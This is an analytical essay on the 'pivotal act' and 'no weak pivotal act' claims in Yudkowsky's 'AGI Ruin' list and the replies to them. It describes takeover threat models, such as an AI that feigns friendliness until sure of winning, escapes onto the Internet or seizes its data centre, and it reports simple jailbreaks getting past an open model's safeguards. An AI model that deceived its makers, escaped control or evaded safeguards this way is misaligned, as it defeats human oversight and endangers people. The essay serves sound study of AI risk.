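# The pivotal-act claims in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" and the replies to them

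## The list, its author and the terms it relies on

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* is an essay that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on 5 June 2022 on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and the risks of AI. It gives 43 numbered reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone on Earth. Most of the points are about how hard it is to make a powerful AI safe. In points 6 and 7, which are about strategy, Yudkowsky argues that someone must use an AGI to perform a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building one that destroys the world, and that no AI weak enough to be harmless can do it. Much of the rest of the list depends on these two claims, because they determine how powerful a system people would have to make safe.

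Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent years on technical research into controlling AI smarter than people. He had first wanted to build such an AI himself. Transformer's *Book Review* of his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how he turned to making AI safe and warning people about it, and how his warnings led some readers to build it. Greg Brockman, an avid reader of his, later co-founded OpenAI. Yudkowsky also introduced DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to their first major backer, Peter Thiel. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said that Yudkowsky has "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else."

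By the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky had more or less given up hope. On 1 April, in a post ostensibly written as an April Fool's joke, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes the post's opening claim that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the problem, or even try very hard. He published the list nine weeks later.

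Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he tried several times to produce a well-organized version and failed. He explains that readers have different reasons for thinking AGI survivable, each wants their own reason answered first, and some get loudly upset when it isn't. He published what he called "a poorly organized list of individual rants" because the alternative was to publish nothing. Three preliminary points, numbered −3 to −1, set the ground rules. In Section A (points 1 to 9) he argues that nobody can avoid the problem, in Section B (10 to 36) he covers the technical difficulties, and in Section C (37 to 43) he complains about the state of the field. Because each point answers a particular hope, a single argument can be spread across several points. For instance, the claim that no weak system suffices appears in points 7, 11 and 30.

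MIRI later published its own edition on its website, with a shorter, unnumbered Section C. That edition replaces "pivotal act" with "pivotal use" in points 6 and 7 but keeps the older phrase in points 11 and 30. Those points are otherwise almost word for word the same.

### The basic terms

AGI means AI that can do the whole range of mental work that people can do, including learning fields that are new to it. DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself, but it could not write a letter, whereas an AGI could learn Go, protein chemistry and contract law. Yudkowsky uses AlphaZero to argue that AI is not limited to human ability, and in the list "AGI" often means something well above human level. In the 2025 book, he and his co-author Nate Soares call that artificial superintelligence. A LessWrong *Book Review* quotes their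 definition of it as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI to pursue goals its makers find acceptable. The stock example of failure is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It doesn't hate people, but they are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips. The example relies on two assumptions that Yudkowsky expects his readers to hold already. The first, orthogonality, is that high intelligence can serve practically any goal, so an intelligent AI won't automatically be kind. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different goals call for the same means. The paperclip maker, for instance, would want to gain resources, improve itself, and have its programmers think it friendly until it was sure of winning. The list doesn't argue for these assumptions, so a reader who rejects either one will get little from it.

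The *first critical try* is the first time anyone runs an AI at a level where misalignment would be fatal and nobody could correct it afterwards. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that can design microscopic machinery, get onto the Internet without permission and pay an unsuspecting person to mix the ingredients. Engineers can learn a lot beforehand from weaker systems whose failures they survive, but they can't learn from a failure on the first critical try and then try again. Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to this lack of a second attempt. He thinks people would eventually work out how to align AI if they had unlimited attempts.

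An AI is passively safe if it is harmless because it lacks the ability to do great harm, whatever its goals. A rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is passively safe. A very capable AI is not, even if it has behaved perfectly for a year, because it could still do great harm. Yudkowsky compares an AGI strong enough for a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its designers' precautions keep working.

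Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. At the sudden extreme, a single program improves itself into a superintelligence within days or months, before anyone has seen anything comparable. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano counts a more gradual takeoff as slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. "Fast" therefore doesn't always mean sudden, since a takeoff that lasts a couple of years can count as fast on his measure. Christiano once put the chance of a fast takeoff at around 30%. A commenter under lc's *Reevaluating "AGI Ruin" in 2026* reports a recent conversation in which Christiano gave a slow one only 40%. If this secondhand report is accurate, one of the best-known advocates of the gradual picture now thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than he once did. In the list, Yudkowsky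 writes only that fast gains in capability "seem likely".

The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. If the leading company trains a dangerous model, notices the danger and locks the model away, the period continues, because the next company can still train one and may not check as carefully. A pivotal act is supposed to end this period. The phrase is used in the discussion around the list but doesn't occur in the list itself.

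### What would count as success

In one of his preliminary points, Yudkowsky sets a very low bar for alignment. He would accept a powerful AGI that carries out a pivotal engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, about an eighth of humanity. He doesn't ask for a mathematical proof of safety, an AI that shares human values exactly, or certainty. He sets the bar this low because he expects AGI to kill everyone by default, with a probability of roughly one, and thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in making that outcome less than certain. He thinks anyone who managed that could probably bring the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

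Yudkowsky gives no argument for that last step, and it isn't obvious. A team might find a method that works six times in ten and have no idea how to improve it. But the two pivotal-act claims depend little on this step. The low bar matters more because he isn't asking for perfection, so a critic can't answer the list by saying that engineers never need it.

The list sets a low bar for safety, but it also requires the AGI to do something pivotal. A chatbot that never hurts anyone meets the safety bar but doesn't count as success, because somebody else can still build a dangerous system next year. If the requirement to do something pivotal turned out to be unnecessary, people could aim for much weaker systems, and many of the difficulties in Section B would apply less strongly or later.

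Yudkowsky also writes that the list is about what is difficult in practice, not what is impossible in principle. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that turn out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He draws a comparison with the history of activation functions, the formulas that artificial neurons apply to their inputs. For decades researchers mostly used sigmoids, S-shaped curves that do a poor job of carrying the training signal back through many layers. Much later they adopted the ReLU, which returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It is simpler and works far better. Yudkowsky worries that people will face the first critical try with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

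So showing that a solution could exist doesn't answer most of the list. A critic also has to give some reason to think people will find it in time. In point 7, however, Yudkowsky states flatly that no weak but sufficient AI exists, so a single good example would refute him.

### Where "pivotal act" comes from

The term is older than the list. Yudkowsky's circle wrote it up in 2015 on Arbital, a website explaining mathematics and AI alignment. Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, recalls in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) that he only began hearing people discuss it in 2020, and that it caught on when MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* index dates one of these, between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo, to 15 November 2021.

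The original entry defined pivotal *events*, which could be good or bad. An event was pivotal if it settled whether humanity wins or loses, or drastically changed the odds. The examples included both a misaligned AI taking over the universe and preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising. This made conversations confusing, because destroying the world is probably a lot easier than saving it, so asking for the easiest pivotal event would turn up ways to destroy the world when people wanted ways to save it. On 16 November 2021 an editor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, narrowed the term to the good cases.

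Arbital's *Pivotal act*, as it now stands, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later" and calls their harmful counterparts existential catastrophes. Neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis qualifies as pivotal, since the alignment problem would be just as unsolved the next day. A world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies is a borderline case. In one of the clearer positive examples, a limited AI scans fifty human researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so that each does about 27 years of work in one day of outside time. That would not save the world by itself, because they might still fail to solve alignment, but it would change everyone's best strategy.

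The entry counts only large changes as pivotal. It compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are fatal ones. A card that shifts the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. The strict threshold is meant to stop researchers from calling whatever they were going to do anyway "relevant" to survival through a long chain of small effects. That is a reasonable precaution, but it also excludes a hundred measures worth one percentage point each, however much they might achieve together, and leaves open whether they would be enough.

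Yudkowsky uses the term more narrowly in the list than Arbital does. In the list, a pivotal act is a task someone does *with an AGI* that *prevents* others from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. Making people much more intelligent without an AGI would meet Arbital's definition but not the list's. It is unclear whether the fifty fast researchers would meet the list's definition, since they prevent nothing until they come up with something. From here on, "pivotal act" has the list's sense.

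It is unclear how settled the term ever was. A commenter on Raemon's post suspected that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage Arbital describes were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. The list brought the phrase to a much larger audience, many of whom had never seen the definition, and Raemon posted his reminder two days later.

### The replies

The LessWrong copy of the list links to a few hundred later posts and comments. The highest-scoring is Christiano's reply, with 950 points from readers' votes. Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, agrees with much of the list and disputes much of the rest. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wrote specifically about pivotal acts, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz commented on the list as a whole. DeepMind's alignment team published its members' opinions on the individual arguments. Vanessa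 Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, reviewed Christiano's disagreements a year and a half later. In 2026, the pseudonymous LessWrong author lc revisited the list in light of how AI had developed.

| Date | Author |
|---|---|
| 7 June 2022 | Raemon |
| 13 June 2022 | Zvi Mowshowitz |
| 17 June 2022 | Andrew Critch |
| 19 June 2022 | Paul Christiano |
| 12 August 2022 | DeepMind alignment team |
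| 27 December 2023 | Vanessa Kosoy |
| 19 April 2026 | lc |

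## The claim that a pivotal act is required

Yudkowsky argues for a pivotal act in points 4, 5 and 6. He doesn't set the argument out in order, and for one step a reader has to look ahead to point 7. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. Once one actor can build an AI that destroys the world, others soon can too: five more within two years.
2. If the leading actors hold back, they delay this but don't prevent it.
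3. At least one of the actors who reach that level will run an unaligned system, which will kill everyone.
4. A system too weak to be dangerous won't stop them.
5. People can't stop them without an AGI either.
6. So whoever has AGI, while only one or a few actors have it, must use one powerful enough to stop the rest.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect rivals to catch up. GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep finding and publishing better algorithms. A better algorithm gets the same result from less computing power, so actors with a smaller and smaller share of the world's chips can do what only the leader could do before. More actors will therefore follow the first five rivals. Yudkowsky calls this a time limit. He thinks it would threaten humanity even if people had unlimited safe retries, and that they must also succeed on the first critical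 try, which would be a threat even if they had unlimited time.

He uses the figure of two years loosely. Elsewhere in the list, a rival destroys the world after six months, a year or three years. His argument would hold for any of these figures, because it requires only that the gap be too short for people to remove the danger some other way.

Yudkowsky writes that if all the powerful actors together refrained from building AGI, weaker ones would still build it later, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. In 2022 he saw little sign that even the powerful actors would cooperate. He gave the example of Facebook AI Research, a large laboratory whose leaders, he thought, openly disdained all talk of AGI safety.

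Yudkowsky says little in these three points about why somebody would run an unaligned system, leaving that to Section B, where he argues that alignment fails by default. The number of actors also matters. Suppose each of six actors had only a 10% chance of running a fatal system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. With twenty actors it would be about 88%. The independence assumption is doubtful, since a laboratory could publish a reliable method and lower the risk for everyone, while a flaw in a method they all used could affect them all. Still, a reader who is far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about any one laboratory might reasonably worry about the combined risk from twenty.

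The list gives very little support for the claim that people can't stop dangerous AGI projects without an AGI of their own. In a parenthesis in point 7, Yudkowsky says that the other actors don't want to be stopped and are on roughly the same level as whoever tries to stop them. That isn't enough to support the claim. Without the claim, the rest of the argument shows only that someone has to stop the dangerous projects, and a coalition of governments with inspectors might do that as well as an AGI.

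### The sponge

In point 5, Yudkowsky argues that building only a weak AI is not enough. He writes that people who just need an object that does nothing dangerous could try a sponge, which is passively safe, but that building a sponge doesn't prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later.

People keep asking Yudkowsky why they can't use AI only for some particular task that seems safe, and he says he almost always gives one of two answers. Sometimes the task requires thinking powerful enough to be dangerous. More often the task is safe enough, but doing it wouldn't stop other laboratories from continuing their AI work. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff.

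This reply works well against anyone who thinks a laboratory has done its part once its own product is harmless, but less well against someone who wants to use harmless systems to make the other laboratories safer or to persuade governments to restrain them. Yudkowsky's answer to that person depends on how much such systems could achieve, and the sponge example doesn't help him there because a sponge can't do either of those things.

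### Burning all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". An AGI would design microscopic machines that find and destroy the world's GPUs, leaving its rivals with nothing to train a dangerous AI on. Chip factories would still be standing, so the machines would presumably have to keep destroying new GPUs.

Yudkowsky doesn't propose burning GPUs. The machines that did it would have to operate in a very complicated open environment, and he thinks this would make the AI needlessly difficult to align. He chose the example because every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can openly advocate and still get a hearing. Since he doesn't advocate burning GPUs, he can use it to discuss how much power a pivotal act requires without defending a plan.

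Yudkowsky says he doesn't recommend burning all GPUs. He calls it "a mild overestimate" of the power, and of the level of machine thinking, that someone would need to stop others from destroying the world. His denial depends on the word "overestimate", because if nothing easier were enough, burning the GPUs would be the smallest sufficient act and therefore the right answer. So he is committed to the existence of a somewhat easier act that would be enough, though he doesn't name it.

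Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment proposals, asking how anyone could use a given proposal to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail this test because the system either can't do anything that powerful, or can but is no longer easy to align.

In point 26, Yudkowsky imagines that DeepMind has a tool that reads a model's internal workings and detects when the model is planning to kill people. The tool detects such a plan in a medium-strength system, and DeepMind refuses to run the system. The tool has done what its makers wanted, but DeepMind still doesn't have a stronger system that it can trust, so it can't shut down anyone's GPUs, and Facebook AI Research destroys the world two years later. By the standard of the test, the tool hasn't solved the problem, though it might well be part of a solution.

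Yudkowsky argues that a system too weak to be dangerous could not perform a pivotal act. An AI capable of burning the GPUs can also build nanotechnology, and its operators have supposedly authorized it to do so. It is therefore working in a dangerous field at a dangerous level of ability, and its safety depends entirely on how well they have aligned it. He thinks the same is true of any realistic way of using an AGI to stop half a dozen other would-be AGI builders.

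Because burning all GPUs is an overestimate of what is needed, using it as a test can also reject a scheme that would have been good enough. A method might work on an AI capable of the easier act Yudkowsky doesn't name, but fail on one that can burn GPUs. If the overestimate is mild, the test wrongly rejects few schemes. But readers can't check how mild it is without knowing the easier act, and critics tend to think the gap is wide. lc, for instance, objects that pausing AI progress is a different task from burning all GPUs and takes different skills. For someone who agrees, failing the GPU test is weak evidence that a scheme is useless.

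### The later wording

MIRI's own edition, which has "pivotal use" in points 6 and 7, also changes the opening of point 6. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that "we need to align the performance of some large task". The later text begins "Success in AI alignment means aligning the performance of some large task". The 2022 sentence makes a claim about what people need, which a critic can dispute, while the later one reads more like a definition. By that definition, a laboratory whose perfectly obedient AI does nothing pivotal hasn't succeeded at alignment. The change doesn't strengthen the case for needing a pivotal act, since the reasoning that follows is the same.

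Points 11 and 30 keep the older term, which plainly means the same thing as the new one. MIRI last updated the page on 21 May 2025 but may have changed the wording earlier. The closing note includes no reason for the change. Some critics object to the word "act", but the argument that a pivotal act is required doesn't depend on that word.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Nobody has built an AI that can destroy the world, so researchers can't measure how long others would take to build a second one, but they can measure how long developers take to match one another's ordinary models. Most of these measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

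*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared major open-weight releases since May 2024 with the first publicly available closed models that had scored as well on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been only 64 days when its weights came out a month before. The date of measurement matters because this gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

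Several earlier flagship releases started between two and six months behind. Llama 3.1 405B, which started 71 days behind, came from Meta, the owner of the laboratory in Yudkowsky's example. His example had put that laboratory six months behind.

The gap also depends on the test. *Open-weight models*, an index of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives an average general lag of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months, down from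 six to ten through most of 2025.

*How far behind are open models?* compares models across 17 benchmarks and puts the lag of open models at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. If so, public scores understate how far behind followers are.

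Rivals with closed models can be even closer to the leader. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that a Claude model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. If Anthropic is taken as the leader, five other actors are within about seven months of it: OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the makers of Kimi and GLM. The count is rough because it mixes different tests, but on this evidence Yudkowsky's figure of two years looks too long.

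GLM-5.3 is also a small-scale example of how a leader's caution can fail to restrain other developers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. Anthropic gave access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after announcing the model, Anthropic was writing about Zhipu's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, whereas the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has some interest in showing that its own models are safer.

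The leader held back, and a follower caught up and took less care, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But defenders also used those five months to find flaws before attackers had similar tools, and they could keep finding them afterwards. Yudkowsky would say that an AI able to destroy the world would leave defenders no time to continue. The case is therefore stronger evidence that dangerous abilities spread than it is that their spread must be fatal.

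None of these figures measures how long a rival would take to match a *world-ending* capability. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the leaders' true lead is longer than it looks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies can build on American work by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs, or by stealing American algorithms and models. Rivals could not distil a very dangerous model that a company kept to itself, but they might still steal it.

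Measuring a lead in months could also be misleading. If AI systems were doing most of the research by then, a leader might make more progress in three months than it now makes in years. Its rivals could be as close in time as they are now but too far behind in ability to catch up. That wouldn't make anyone safe, because a rival could destroy the world without overtaking the leader if it reached the dangerous level before someone stopped it.

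I would reject the premise only if the measurements were very wrong. Even if the lag were five times Raschka's figure for Kimi, the nearest open-weight rival would still arrive in about fifteen months.

 

A short gap supports Yudkowsky's claim that others will catch up, but it also gives the first actor very little time to align an AGI, choose a pivotal act and carry it out. With a three-month lead, the strategy in point 6 looks close to hopeless even to someone who accepts every step of the argument for it.

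### Whether restraint only delays the danger

In the clearest recent case of restraint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced at the end of November 2026 that the company was delaying the main training run for its next model by six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

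Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested that rule in the same group's model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. During the wait, researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse.

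In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a stricter measure that would gain more time. Auditors would verify how AI companies use their computing power, and a cap would limit the share used to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

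These numbers fit Yudkowsky's view that restraint only delays the danger, but they are weak evidence for it. They come from a model of a process that nobody has observed, and they estimate the effects of mild measures. Point 4 is about all the powerful actors refraining together. We can learn almost nothing about that from an estimate of what happens when one company postpones one training run, and nothing about how fast rivals catch up.

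Yudkowsky doesn't mention that a leader who slows down may also slow the followers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would too, because they would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. The followers would still reach the same capabilities eventually, but later than if their progress didn't depend on the leader's.

Many employees of frontier AI companies seem to agree that restraint is hard to manage alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them state that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools, and don't call for a pivotal act.

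### A halt enforced by governments

lc thinks point 4 is probably wrong, and cites Yudkowsky himself as a witness. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for governments to stop the development of superintelligence worldwide, which would make little sense if nobody could decide not to build it. lc allows that Yudkowsky may be clutching at straws, having lost hope in a technical solution, but thinks the case for a halt is sound anyway. The resources needed to train a frontier model have grown exponentially since 2022, and making and running one takes the close cooperation of many hundreds of thousands of people. A binding treaty might be politically difficult. But lc thinks existing governments could prevent the development or deployment of AI for more than two years if they were serious about it, even while algorithms improved.

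A commenter defending Yudkowsky replied that lc had left out the rest of point 4, which says that restraint by powerful actors doesn't lift the time limit *unless* progress in hardware and software stops completely across the whole Earth. Yudkowsky therefore hadn't denied that a halt could work. The commenter argued that without such a halt, somebody in a small country with enough GPUs will eventually build AGI, though a treaty would help a great deal.

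The defender is right that calling for a worldwide halt in 2025 doesn't contradict a 2022 passage that made an exception for one. But the exception weakens point 6 more than the defender admits. If governments can impose and maintain a halt, people can stop the dangerous projects without an AGI, and it no longer follows that whoever builds one first must use it to stop them. The argument shows at most that someone must perform a pivotal act if there is no enforced halt. In 2022 Yudkowsky evidently thought such a halt too unlikely for this condition to need stating.

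How remote such an agreement is depends partly on where the chips are. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022, and about 10% in China. This supports lc's position, because an agreement between those two governments would cover far more of the world's capacity than the phrase "GPUs are everywhere" suggests.

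Over a longer period the evidence favours Yudkowsky. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that trend continued, inspectors who watched only the large data centres would eventually miss important projects. A lasting halt would have to restrict research on algorithms as well, which is presumably why Yudkowsky's exception covers software. Stopping people from having and sharing ideas is harder than counting large industrial installations, which governments have some practice at doing. lc's claim that governments could hold out for more than two years doesn't show that they could hold out for thirty.

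Some of the people who worry most about rivals catching up still favor a treaty. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Yudkowsky could accept both claims, but Lifland concludes that America should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal. One of the deals he has in mind is Plan S, which was drafted by MIRI, the organization Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI is therefore pursuing the exception in point 4.

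A halt would remove the time limit, but even after decades of preparation, whoever eventually ran a dangerous system would still face the first critical try.

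## The claim that no weak system can perform one

Someone who accepts that the other AGI projects have to be stopped might still hope to stop them with an AI too weak to be dangerous. That would be a way around the first critical try, since nobody would die if the AI's makers got its alignment badly wrong. In point 7, Yudkowsky denies that anyone can do this. He calls what people are hoping for a "pivotal weak act", and his description of it has three conditions:

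- The AI is passively safe because it is weak.
- What people do with it is powerful enough to keep any other AGI from destroying the world a year later.
- People can't do the same thing today, without the AI.

He says nobody has named such an act because none exists, and that there is no reason why one should.

The year, like Yudkowsky's other figures, is approximate. He presumably means that the act must still be working when the next project would otherwise have killed everyone. An act that held everybody back for exactly a year and then stopped working would fit the wording, but it would only postpone the problem.

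A pivotal weak act has to be something people can't do today, because Yudkowsky is answering people who propose to wait for AI and then use it. If a plan works without AI, it would be better to carry it out now. Such a plan would refute the claim in point 6 that whoever has AGI must use it to stop the rest, which would be excellent news, but it wouldn't refute point 7. Some of the plans people have put forward as pivotal weak acts are of this kind.

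### The case for the claim

Yudkowsky's main argument is that preventing any other AGI from being built takes a lot of power, because the other actors will resist and are about as capable as whoever tries to stop them. He concludes that a system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to overcome them.

A commenter on the list offered a more specific version. A pivotal act has to disrupt the plans of an AGI laboratory's rivals, and the laboratory's own defences are presumably no better than theirs. A system that can disrupt the rivals' plans should therefore be able to disrupt its owner's too, for instance by taking control of the data centre it runs in. The commenter allowed that this doesn't lead directly to the end of the world. But it does suggest that the owner would be relying on the system's goals for safety, not on its weakness.

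Another commenter argued that the three conditions can't all hold at once, because an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment can't do anything that a committed group of people couldn't do without it. On this view, anyone who can name a pivotal weak act doesn't need the AI. This is false as a general rule, since a harmless weather-forecasting program does more arithmetic in a minute than a committed group of people could do in their lifetimes. The rule might still hold for the kind of work needed to stop an AGI project, but someone would have to show that it does.

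In point 9, Yudkowsky says that if no weak act exists, the builders of a safe system would have to run one that *could* kill everybody or make itself more dangerous, and rely on having designed it not to. He compares such a system to a nuclear core. Lawsen (2022), in *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'*, a set of quick reactions to each point, calls point 9 "just a restatement of 7". He is right that it adds no evidence, but it does explain why the answer to point 7 matters so much, because an alignment mistake that would be embarrassing in a weak system may be fatal in a strong one.

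Point 11 contains a separate argument, about training. Developers train an AI by letting it attempt a great many tasks, scoring the results and adjusting it. This works well when failures cost little and do no harm, as when a program loses a million games of Go. But a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive, and developers wouldn't get even a thousand failed attempts at burning all the GPUs because, as Yudkowsky remarks, people will notice. An AI that performs a pivotal act must therefore succeed at something it has never practised, using abilities it learned on safer and cheaper tasks. Its good behaviour must also carry over to the new task, and its makers can't test whether it will.

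Yudkowsky says there is no known case of an ability that people could train safely and cheaply, over millions of attempts, and then use to save the world.

In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, lc replies that the way AI has developed makes such cases more likely. Companies now train models on huge numbers of short tasks, and scientists and engineers work closely with the resulting models. People therefore supervise the work, at least at first, and it resembles the training much more than Yudkowsky seems to have anticipated. lc thinks this widens the range of "safe" pivotal acts. A commenter objected that lc is thinking of fairly mundane scientific progress, whereas point 11 is about whether anyone should trust an AGI to design and carry out a pivotal act. The commenter also doubted that companies racing one another would keep people in the loop once AI was far more effective than its supervisors.

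lc's evidence does weaken the argument. If people can divide a large job into short pieces, and an AI has practised each kind of piece, nobody has to trust it with one enormous unpractised leap. But lc doesn't show that any particular pivotal act divides up like this.

### Whether people lack the idea or the labour

Yudkowsky says that people can't stop the other projects now, and infers that they would be resorting to a system for "things you could not figure out how to do yourself". This doesn't follow, because people can know exactly how to do something and still not have enough people to do it.

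A government that wanted to check all the software its hospitals and power stations run on would need more skilled programmers than it could ever hire, but no new ideas. lc gives a small example from his own work. As of April 2026, AI models are much better than he is at looking for security flaws. They quickly read an application's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases, and he can run as many of them as he likes. Yet he thinks he would understand almost everything they do if they explained it as they went, so their advantage over him comes mostly from speed and stamina.

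If what people lack is labour, an AI could supply it without being cleverer than they are, and Yudkowsky's reason for thinking the AI must be dangerous would not apply.

But another reason may be that a workforce large enough to be useful is no longer passively safe. A hundred thousand tireless security researchers could do a great deal of damage, even if each was no better than a good human one. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a dangerous system is an AI that gets onto the Internet without permission and builds something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack. Rivals can also use AI labour. If both sides get ten times as many workers, the side trying to stop the other may be no better off, unless the job is one where extra labour helps inspectors more than it helps people with something to hide.

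Yudkowsky's argument also treats the power of the act and the power of the AI as the same thing. A smoke detector can save a building by alerting firefighters, even though it can't put out the fire itself. Governments already have courts, customs officers and armies, and they may only lack something fairly small to stop dangerous AI projects, such as a reliable way to tell whether another country is cheating on an agreement. An AI that supplied only this missing piece could be far less powerful than the act it made possible.

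The comparison between a laboratory's defences and its rivals' defences doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim here. A program that helps inspectors find a hidden data centre could also find its owner's data centre, but couldn't take it over. Part of the arrangement would still be dangerous, because governments aren't passively safe either, but the danger would be the familiar one of powerful governments rather than an AI that people had failed to align.

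This shows only that Yudkowsky's general argument has a gap. He could fairly ask what the small missing piece is.

### How much the failed searches prove

"There are no pivotal weak acts" is a universal negative. To establish it, Yudkowsky needs either a general argument that rules out every example or a search thorough enough that it would have found one. Physicists can dismiss a new perpetual motion machine without examining it because the conservation of energy rules it out. Yudkowsky has no comparable law, but he has a plausible argument about power and the fact that people have looked. In point 11, he says that pivotal weak acts aren't known, "and not for want of people looking for them".

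The value of a failed search as evidence depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose someone starts with a 50% probability that a pivotal weak act exists. Let *q* be the chance that, if one did exist, somebody would have found and published it by now. After the search fails, the probability that one exists is (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*). If *q* is 90%, the probability falls from 50% to about 9%. If *q* is 30%, it falls only to about 41%.

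*On AGI Ruin* (Mowshowitz, 2022) gives two reasons to think *q* is low. First, people who found a pivotal weak act might have very good reasons to say nothing. Mowshowitz writes that he wouldn't publish an idea he thought would work, and that it certainly wouldn't be inside the Overton window. Second, the searchers may share blind spots, in which case a hundred failures are little more evidence than a few would be. He agrees that there is no publicly known act that anyone could carry out, and that people have searched a lot in public.

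Yudkowsky's own behaviour supports the point about secrecy. In a discussion of the list, he said that the pivotal task he thinks easiest to align is simpler than disassembling all the GPUs, and that he chooses not to name it. He doesn't think this task is weak enough to be safe. But if he keeps his best idea to himself, others may be too.

The public search also looks surprisingly small. LessWrong's index page for pivotal acts is marked as a stub and lists twelve posts, one of which is a question about what to do with a pre-order if you live in Russia. Two of the others propose specific acts: an AI that only proves mathematical theorems, and bacteria that decompose metal. The first has 10 points from readers' votes and four comments, and the second has 9 points and nine comments. One reader of Mowshowitz's reply was confused to find so little discussion of something so central, and suggested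 a private essay contest in which trusted experts would read the entries and release only the harmless ones.

The index surely misses a good deal, including long comment threads and whatever people said in private. Still, the written record doesn't look like the result of an exhaustive search. It supports the claim that nobody has publicly named a workable pivotal weak act, but gives much less support to the claim that "nothing like that exists".

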